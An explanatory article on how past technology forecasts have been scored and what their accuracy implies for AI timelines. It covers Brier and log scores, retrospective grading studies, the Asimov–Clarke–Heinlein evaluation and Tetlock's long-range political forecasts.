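# What the track record of short-horizon technology predictions says about AI timelines

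## AI timelines and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of general ability. The most complete timelines give a probability for every year, but more often a timeline is a single date, the median, by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. The level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had given a median forecast of November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

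Nobody yet knows how accurate predicted dates for AGI are. The usual way to estimate this is to check how the same people or methods did on technology forecasts whose dates have passed, most of which were made one to three years ahead. How much that helps depends on how one scores the old forecasts and how similar a forecast about next year is to a forecast about AGI.

### Why nobody can score a timeline directly

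A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and soon learns whether each was right, but AGI will arrive at most once. A forecasting question is resolved when it is settled by its stated criteria once the outcome is known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, puts the lack of any resolved AGI forecast first among the obstacles to judging AGI forecasters.

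People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that it had, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found one Google vice president who dates AGI to the first large language models, and veterans of AGI research who think today's systems still fall short. An AGI forecast can only be scored against a particular definition, and the choice of definition could change the arrival date by years.

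Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to assess timelines using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to one year: the midpoint if the source gave a range, the year given a 50% chance if there was one, or the median expert's date if the source reported a group's predictions. If a source dated only a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

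The predicted dates for AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common, but the dates also clustered. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failures.

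The finding about experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" came from a column recording how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on expert judgement without further reasons. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error. When Armstrong redid the chart with better groups, 54% of predictions from people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years out, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism. The data were sparse, but the groups differed. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses a cleaned version of the same data, the median prediction since 2000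 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues still quote the original finding without the correction.

The spread of the predictions holds up as a finding and, more weakly, so does the bunching. The spread alone is a strong reason to distrust single dates, since predictions fifty years apart cannot both be close. But the 95 predictions are little evidence about accuracy. Eighty of them had not failed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, and a person who said in 2010 that AI was twenty years off may yet turn out right. Their similarity to the failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only predictions with fairly near dates could have failed by 2012, so the failed group could not include anyone who had said "a century". Predictions that give only a year also omit the probability, so readers cannot tell a confident forecaster from a hesitant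 one.

Public predictions also have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful cases, and compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, perhaps because people with an exciting date are more likely to announce it.

Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well at tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts and, above all, give quick feedback. Predicting when AGI will arrive has almost none of these features, and most people who do it never find out how accurate they were.

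Nearer forecasts do supply feedback, so people use them as a substitute for forecasts of AGI. A question such as whether an AI system will pass a given score on a given test by December resolves in December, and a forecaster can answer fifty like it. For example, Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) judged several groups of forecasters by 18 months of AI progress. This approach assumes that whatever makes someone good at the December question also helps with AGI. Sarma and colleagues doubt that one can take this for granted, because a person may be reliable on short-range, precisely worded questions but unreliable on long-range, vague ones.

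### Scoring a probability

A single forecast that AI will "probably" do something by next summer is consistent with either outcome, and so is a single forecast of 70%. Many numerical forecasts can be tested together, because about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

The most common score is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability given, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not) and square the result; then average over all questions. In symbols, with f for the forecast, o for the outcome and N for the number of questions:

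Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of ten events and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10, so the forecaster's average score is 0.21. Someone who answered 50% on every question would score 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

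Without squaring, the score would be the plain gap between forecast and outcome. The honest 70% forecaster would then average 0.42 and a person who claimed certainty about all ten would average 0.30, so the rule would reward overstated confidence. A scoring rule is "proper", as MacKay explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), when forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect.

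This is how four ways of answering the same ten questions come out when seven of the events happen:

| Probability given to every event | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time gets the same expected Brier score as someone who always says 50%, and a worse expected log score. The log score penalizes mistakes especially heavily near certainty. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by about 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not.

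The log score also works for dates, so it could in principle score an AI timeline. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the correct date, which is how much probability per unit of time the forecaster placed around that date. A forecast concentrated on a narrow range of dates therefore scores very well if the correct date falls within that range and very badly if it doesn't. Metaculus adds a small amount of evenly spread probability to every forecast so that no one can score minus infinity.

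A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that a forecaster ought to beat. The easiest baseline to beat is answering 50% to every question. A harder one is the base rate, the share of similar events that usually happen. In the ten-question example, anyone who knew only that seven in ten such events happen would also have answered 70% each time and scored 0.21. The forecaster did better than answering 50% throughout, but showed no ability to tell which seven events would happen. For technology, natural baselines are "nothing changes" and "the recent trend continues", and the second can be hard to beat.

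A forecaster can be well calibrated and still give readers little useful information. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether AI will reach various milestones within a year, and 20 resolve yes. One forecaster gives every milestone a 20% chance. Another gives 60% to 20 milestones, of which 12 happen, and 10% to the other 80, of which 8 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has told the reader nothing about which milestones to expect. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.12, where lower is better. The second scores better entirely because they separated the likelier milestones from the less likely ones.

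MacKay sets out the algebra behind this. An average Brier score equals the uncertainty in the questions, minus a credit for sorting them into more and less likely, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Statisticians call the credit "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, the second forecaster's credit is 0.04, and both forecasters' penalties are zero. If a group is well calibrated on AI, its penalty is small, but its credit may be small too.

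### Comparing one record with another

The uncertainty term also makes scores from different sets of questions incomparable. A forecaster who knows only the base rate scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. MacKay considers dividing each score by its local baseline, but finds that this introduces other distortions and concludes that "there is no fair way to compare scores in different tournaments."

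People compare forecasting scores even when the questions differ. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135 (lower is better). Two earlier studies put the human crowd at 0.149 and 0.121, so o3 does better than the crowd in one comparison and worse in the other. Because each study used different questions, neither comparison is strong evidence of whether o3 forecasts better than the crowd. Lu also gives this warning but accepts the figures as a rough guide.

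The problem gets worse when forecasters pick their own questions, because picking easy ones improves their score. Comparing people on the same question fixes this. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each forecaster with the average for that question, and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts from each forecast's score the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. Another method is to estimate how hard each question was and adjust for it, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that this fails for a new set of questions, which has no difficulty estimates yet. People who make public predictions about technology mostly choose their own questions, and often nobody else has answered the same ones.

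Luck also affects which forecaster scores best. MacKay imagines a contest between a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event and one who is always ten percentage points off. When the events are close to coin flips, the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions, and about 2% over 400. With many contestants, winning is even weaker evidence of skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question tournaments and found that the winner is less likely than one would guess to be among the handful of best forecasters.

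Those calculations treat the questions as independent, but questions about AI often aren't. If progress speeds up for one underlying reason, dozens of forecasts about test scores, revenue and new products can all miss in the same direction, and a hundred questions then provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. Largely for this reason, Metaculus gives less weight in its tournaments to questions whose outcomes are closely correlated.

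One wrong median is therefore very weak evidence of poor calibration. A median splits the forecaster's probability in half, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see the outcome come before the median half the time and after it the other half. If AGI by Metaculus' criteria arrived in 2034, it would be more than three years later than the median of November 2030 but still inside the stated range. Nine or more late outcomes in ten independent forecasts would be stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see that only about one time in a hundred. Outcomes that repeatedly fall outside ranges meant to hold 90% of them would also suggest poor calibration. A single miss can be informative if the forecaster gave the true outcome almost no chance, but a reader needs the whole distribution to know that.

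Using a track record as evidence about AI timelines requires choosing whose forecasts to count, over what horizon, and about what question. The choice of forecasters is between individuals and crowds as well as between experts and amateurs. Metaculus reports that its combined forecast does better than most of the people who contribute to it, so a crowd's good record can't be attributed to any one member. The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, averaged 38 days in Lu's test, but for AGI it runs to years or decades. Forecast dates also depend on the question. In mid-2026, the Metaculus median for a "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, about three years before the date for the stronger version.

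## Grading old technology predictions

Only old long-range forecasts have known outcomes. Since at least the 1970s, researchers have checked which predictions in old reports and books came true. The share they report as correct ranges from under 20% to nearly 80%. This range partly reflects the forecasters' skill, but also how difficult the predictions were and how strictly they were graded.

### From a sentence to a score

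A grader first chooses sources, and should do so before knowing how the predictions turned out. Someone who starts from famous predictions will mostly collect lucky hits and embarrassing failures. The grader then extracts every dated claim in those sources, including the dull ones, and decides what each claim means. Finally, the grader finds out whether and when each predicted event happened, and decides how far off a date can be and still count as right.

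All of this takes judgement. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, turned the judgements into written rules in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The rules include a lexicon that gives vague words a fixed meaning. "Soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten, and "significant" growth means growth of more than 15%. Claims worded with "will", "should" or "probably" all count as predictions that something will happen, while claims worded with "may" or "could" don't count as forecasts.

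The same rules count a stated probability of 60% or more as "will happen" and 40% or less as "will not happen". A forecaster who said 60% therefore gets the same mark as one who said 99%. Studies of this kind produce a hit rate, which is not enough on its own to calculate a Brier score or check calibration.

Mullins's researchers looked for at least two independent sources to establish each forecast's outcome. They used only one for 15% of the forecasts, usually because a single body, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, is the authority on the figures. They also recorded how much interpretation each verdict required, which was none for 22%, a little for 37%, a moderate amount for 37% and a lot for 4%.

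Mullins used an error window of 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 counts as correct if it happened between 1997 and 2003. A forecast fails if the event happens too early or too late.

Some graders set a hard deadline instead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and then grades them. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later it graded this as a miss, though later events made that verdict out of date. Its team defends the deadline by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." Under the 30% rule, the same prediction would have had about four more months.

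### The Tauri Group's studies

The largest of these exercises is a 2012 study for the US Department of Defense by the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the study's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents from universities, companies and governments. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and established the outcome of 1,055.

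Forecasts that extended numerical trends did better than forecasts based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than medium-term and long-term ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess by a statistically significant margin.

The analysts excluded vague forecasts, then left about half of the assessable ones unscored because they never verified an outcome. If failed inventions leave fewer documents than successful ones, the unscored half contains more failures than the scored half. The results therefore describe only checkable forecasts about events that left a record.

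*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used about 300 verified forecasts from an earlier round of the project, though people often associate it with the larger set. Of the nine forecast attributes it compared, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts that used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons were more accurate. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

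Fye and colleagues also reported that expert judgement produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods came closest on the date. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. If that holds generally, a survey of AI researchers would be better evidence that AGI is possible than of the year it will arrive.

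A forecast's method and time horizon help only a little in judging whether to trust it. According to New Space Economy, the Tauri analysts could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. Mullins tried again in 2018, with combinations of up to four attributes, and also failed.

### Long-range forecasts and a panel from 1964

The 2018 study began because Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies on long-range forecasts, wanted to know how accurate such forecasts are, both in technology and in other fields. Its staff chose 17 documents with forecast horizons of ten years or more and publicly registered the plan in advance. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from the 16 usable documents and verified the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded.

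These are the success rates for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts:

| Method | Forecasts verified | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 16% |

By subject, forecasts about technology succeeded 37% of the time, close to demographics at 41% and well ahead of the economy at 18%.

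Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single study that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran for RAND in 1964. The other came from a US intelligence report published in 2000. The 16% is therefore mostly a grade for one panel forecasting in the early 1960s. The gap between trends and experts looks large, and Mullins lists it among the key findings, but it is weak evidence about experts in general.

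The figure for quantitative trends has the same weakness, but milder. Half of the 38 successes came from one NASA report on space, which got 19 of 28 predictions right. The other two documents in that group, on population and agriculture, together got 19 of 50 right, or 38%, the same rate as for models.

Mullins calculates that if quantitative trends and experts were equally accurate, a gap this wide between them would have about a one in ten thousand chance of occurring. But the test assumes that the forecasts are independent, and sixty forecasts from one panel share the panel's assumptions and its year. Studies of cost curves test trends more cleanly because they compare many extrapolations with the same kind of outcome.

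The 2018 data also fail to support the idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while trends are better for predicting when. In the trimmed set that Mullins analysed, the predicted event had happened at some point for 19 of 58 expert forecasts (33%) and 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends (67%). One panel can't overturn the earlier result, but that result isn't secure enough to rely on.

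Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21%. Trend analysis, models and scenarios exceeded that rate by margins that chance would rarely produce, but expert sourcing fell below it, at 17% after the removal of outliers. Mullins nevertheless reports, as another key finding, that every method beats an uninformed guess. The statistical test was for whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. Expert sourcing was not clearly worse, but that does not show it was better.

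### Why success did not fall with the horizon

In the 2018 study, forecasts about the distant future succeeded as often as forecasts about the next ten years. This contradicts the earlier Tauri results, possibly because the study's error window is a percentage of the forecast horizon. A 10-year forecast can miss by three years in either direction and still count as correct, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine.

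Mullins's own appendix shows how much this helps. It assumes that an event is equally likely to fall in any of 59 years. For a forecast made t years ahead, the window covers 1 + 0.6t years, so a random guess succeeds with probability (1 + 0.6t)/59. For ten years that is 7/59, or 12%. Set beside the success rates, the figures look like this:

| Forecast horizon | Error allowed either way | A random guess succeeds | Forecasts that succeeded |
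|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3 years | 12% | 34% |
| 11–20 years | about 3 to 6 years | 13–22% | 33% |
| 21–36 years | about 6 to 11 years | 23–38% | 36% |

The 10-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, while the longest ones may have done no better than guessing. The flat success rate is therefore no evidence that accuracy holds up over decades. This comparison doesn't measure how fast accuracy decays, though, because the 59-year assumption is artificial and the documents behind each row differ.

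The finding that long-range forecasts err equally in both directions has a different problem. The timing analysis covers only 236 of 423 forecasts, because a predicted date can be checked against the actual date only if the event has happened. A prediction of an invention that never arrived is about as over-optimistic as a prediction can be, but it isn't counted in the average. The 19 expert predictions that came true did so about six years sooner than predicted, on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, although two-thirds of what they predicted had not happened.

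Some individual verdicts are also odd. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, points out in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the grading rules treat every forecast as a claim that something will first happen around a given year. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. It counts as wrong, with an error of 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

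A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. The study counted the forecast as a failure because the share had passed 55% in 1985, just outside the grading window. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though its collection of forecasts is still useful for anyone who wants to grade them by other rules.

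### Differences between fields

Reviews of old forecasts agree more on which subjects are easy to predict. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a 1976 review in which George Wise sorted a large number of predictions into 18 technological areas. The share that were right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but could not explain the difference from their data.

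Albright (2002) found the same pattern in one of the best-known works of professional futurism, *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. The book made 100 forecasts of technical innovations. About 80% of those on computing were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. A plausible reason is that the cost of computing fell steadily for decades, so anyone who expected more and cheaper computers could extrapolate a reliable trend.

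That is only mildly encouraging for AI timelines, because predicting that computers will become cheaper and more widespread is different from predicting that machines will be able to do a stated kind of thinking. The RAND panel made both kinds of prediction in 1964. Nobody can confidently grade its forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, since it is unclear, for example, whether a chess program counts.

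*The Year 2000* also shows how much a score depends on the grader, because two of these studies graded it. Albright judged about 45% of its predictions correct overall. Mullins verified 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%. The two sets of forecasts are not identical, since Mullins included predictions about population and the workforce.

Readers disagree about what 45% means. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be claiming 90–95% confidence, and on that reading they were grossly overconfident. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, replies in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that overconfidence and ignorance are separate faults, and that people who get 40–50% of interesting predictions right know something about the future, even if they present it with too much certainty.

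A reader who knows that a group of forecasters is right 45% of the time can treat each "will" in their forecasts as a 45% chance and still learn something, provided that the events would have seemed much less likely without the forecast. A hit rate doesn't show whether they would have. Karnofsky found overall hit rates of 76% and 37% in the abstracts of two further studies, but could not interpret either without a sense of how hard the predictions were.

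### The dispute over the "Big Three"

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics answered that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. To test this, he asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. All three were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not favour people known for accurate predictions.

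Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and took eight weeks over the whole job. Graders marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also rated its difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for predictions with no trend to go on. Karnofsky counted only predictions at least 30 years ahead, and left the ambiguous group out when working out the percentages. The last column below puts that group back in and treats it as wrong:

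| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate with the third group as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concludes that Asimov looks impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Gavin Leech of Arb reached a similar view in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), judging the writers neither great nor terrible.

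Stricter grading lowers the scores. A strict grader would drop the truly ambiguous predictions and count near misses as wrong, which gives a figure between the last two columns. The effect is biggest in small groups. Of Asimov's predictions about what technology could do, 11 were right, 4 were wrong and 8 were in the third group. He scores 73% by Karnofsky's count, which leaves out the eight, and 48% if they count as misses.

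Graders also differ in how strictly they treat wording. Mullins's rules would discard a statement that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could prove it wrong, while a lenient grader can count it as a success. A prediction that an existing trend will become "more important" is nearly as safe. Keeping such statements raises the hit rate even if the writer foresaw nothing. A grader who reads each sentence literally and discards the safe ones can therefore find futurists hopeless, while one who looks for the spirit of the prediction can find them respectable, even if the two mostly agree about what happened.

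The futurist Ray Kurzweil has a similarly mixed record. In 1999 he made predictions about 2009 and 2019. For 2009, graders rated about as many "true or weakly true" as "false or weakly false". For 2019, they rated 52% false outright, and the two false categories together outnumbered the two true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine. That judgement depends a good deal on the "weakly true" predictions, which may not be useful to a reader who wants to act on a prediction.

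For AI timelines, the weakest part of the Big Three exercise is its treatment of dates. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. A "right" mark on one of these means that the thing exists by now, whether or not the writer knew when it would arrive. Only 25 predictions were about technology, rated difficult and explicitly dated. Of those, 11 were right, 7 wrong, and 7 ambiguous or near misses.

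Karnofsky's broader argument does not depend on precise dates. The three writers guessed casually, without probabilities or much analysis, and still got a fair share of nonobvious things right. AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves in calibration. Karnofsky argues that even if their predictions are only as good as Asimov's, people should take the prospect of transformative AI seriously.

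This is a reasonably good answer to the claim that long-range prediction is hopeless. It gives much less support to any particular year, because nobody has shown that the additional effort improves forecasts decades ahead. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, and he judges the writers by how surprising he finds their predictions. Other readers may judge this differently, particularly now that they know which inventions succeeded.

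Grading can be unstable even with shared rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two of OpenAI's language models from 2024 repeat Arb's work on one newspaper article by Asimov. Across different runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, and o1 found between 12 and 17.

In a typical run, the model's list included matches for ten of Arb's 14 predictions, and the model gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. The model was generally harsher than Arb. Spicer had already adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer together, so independent graders might agree less often. Today's models are far more capable, but greater capability doesn't settle what counts as a near miss.

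### Why old records are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser surveyed studies of past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how much to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. The survey covers studies by Albright, by Fye and colleagues, and by Kott and Perconti, whose 2018 study looked at military technology forecasts 20 to 30 years out, among others. Muehlhauser found that all of them suffered from many of the same problems, and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasting exercises.

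Vague wording is the most familiar problem. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to grade. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be right or wrong depending on what counts as reliable. Precise forecasts can also be uncheckable, because statistical definitions change. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that Mullins's team found counted people from age 15.

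Old forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their calibration usually can't be tested. Usually nobody recorded a baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so a high score may just mean the questions were easy. For example, anyone in 1990 could have correctly predicted that the world would have more than five billion people in 2000.

Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the predictions, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked have little reason to prefer an accurate prediction to an interesting one.

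Even where one method clearly scored higher, the reason is usually unclear, because nobody assigned methods to questions at random. NASA's engineers extended trends in space hardware, while RAND's panel imagined the future of technology as a whole, so their forecasts differ in subject, period and ambition as well as method. We also don't know how closely any of these exercises resemble the forecasts readers care about today.

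Modern forecasting questions about AI avoid several of these faults because they often come with written criteria, a closing date and a probability, but the uncertainty about relevance remains.

### Grading too early

Grading forecasts too early creates a further bias, which affects recent AI forecasts most. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives 2030 as the median date for each of ten AI milestones. In 2027 a grader finds that two have happened and scores only those. Both happened about three years before the predicted date, so the average error makes the forecaster's dates look much too late.

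Any forecaster who named 2030 would look too slow in 2027, because only milestones that arrived early have an error to include in the average. A milestone that will arrive on time in 2030 is still pending, and so is one that will arrive in 2036. The forecaster would look too slow even if the remaining eight milestones never happened. The failed AGI predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database have the opposite bias, since they were all too fast.

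Mullins guarded against this by excluding any forecast whose error window was still open. That ruled out forecasts made in 1950 about 2005, whose window of more than 16 years on either side would not close until 2021, but allowed forecasts made in 2000 about the same year. Under the same rule, the grader of the ten AI milestones would have to wait until the middle of 2031.

That is a long time to wait when the forecasts are about AI, and people often start grading AI scenarios while much of the scenario still lies ahead. A full probability distribution allows a fair early check. The grader looks up the chance that the forecaster gave each milestone of arriving by the end of 2027, and scores all ten, including those that have not happened. If each chance was 20%, two arrivals would match the forecast. If those chances were right and the milestones were independent, six or more would arrive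 less than 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the forecast was too slow. It would be weaker evidence if the milestones all depend on the same underlying progress.

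## How accuracy changes with the forecast horizon

To apply the record of short-horizon predictions to AI timelines, we need some idea of how fast accuracy falls at longer horizons. The evidence for technology in general is mixed. The Tauri Group's 2012 study found that accuracy declined with the horizon, but Mullins's follow-up did not. The most careful long-running record of forecasts covers world politics.

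### Political forecasts one to five years ahead

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to put probabilities on political and economic outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. They forecast outcomes for countries inside and outside their specialities. Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, compared their short-term forecasts, of one or two years, with their long-term ones, mostly of three to five.

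Tetlock and Dan Gardner later wrote that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out." Open Philanthropy's review went back to the scores and found a smaller drop than that sentence suggests. In rough percentages, the scores are:

| Forecasts | Average gap between probability and frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
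| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The experts' calibration barely changed. They lost about a fifth of their ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, which brought them down to the level of the non-experts. Even at one or two years, they predicted only about a sixth of the variation, so the small decline is not very reassuring about longer horizons.

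Better forecasters seem to lose less accuracy as the horizon lengthens, at least up to a year. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most questions ran for one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier rounds, did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. According to Open Philanthropy's review, this is compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons, though the data stop at about a year. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists the imperfect fit between excellent forecasters and long-term questions as one obstacle.

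### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some questions that took until 2022 to resolve. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

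Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Each additional year worsened the Brier score by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, or about 0.04 and 0.10 over twenty years. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons, where accuracy fell more slowly, but not on borders.

Some of that growth in error comes from the questions rather than the forecasters. Only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts came true within five years, compared with five within 25 years. Someone who knew these totals in advance, but not which countries were involved, would have scored about 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25, a bigger rise than the forecasters' own. The specialists beat this baseline by wide margins at 10 and 25 years.

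A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions about nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Both scores are higher than the 0.86 for border changes five years ahead. In this study, the subject affected accuracy more than a 20-year difference in horizon did.

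The results show that some things can be forecast 25 years out, but they came from favourable conditions. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that rarely change, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The nuclear scores depend on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and 65% of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

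Psychologists have also repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast yearly chances add up over long horizons. If an event has a constant, independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 5% yearly chance becomes about 40% over ten years. Someone with a good record on one-year questions could still give a poor ten-year forecast because of this error alone. The calculation is harder for AI because the yearly chance probably isn't constant.

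### AI questions from 2021 to 2023

AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks developers use to compare systems, change quickly. The main scored forecasts relevant to forecast horizon are now old, since they resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For numerical questions like these, a log score of zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus's combined forecast averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

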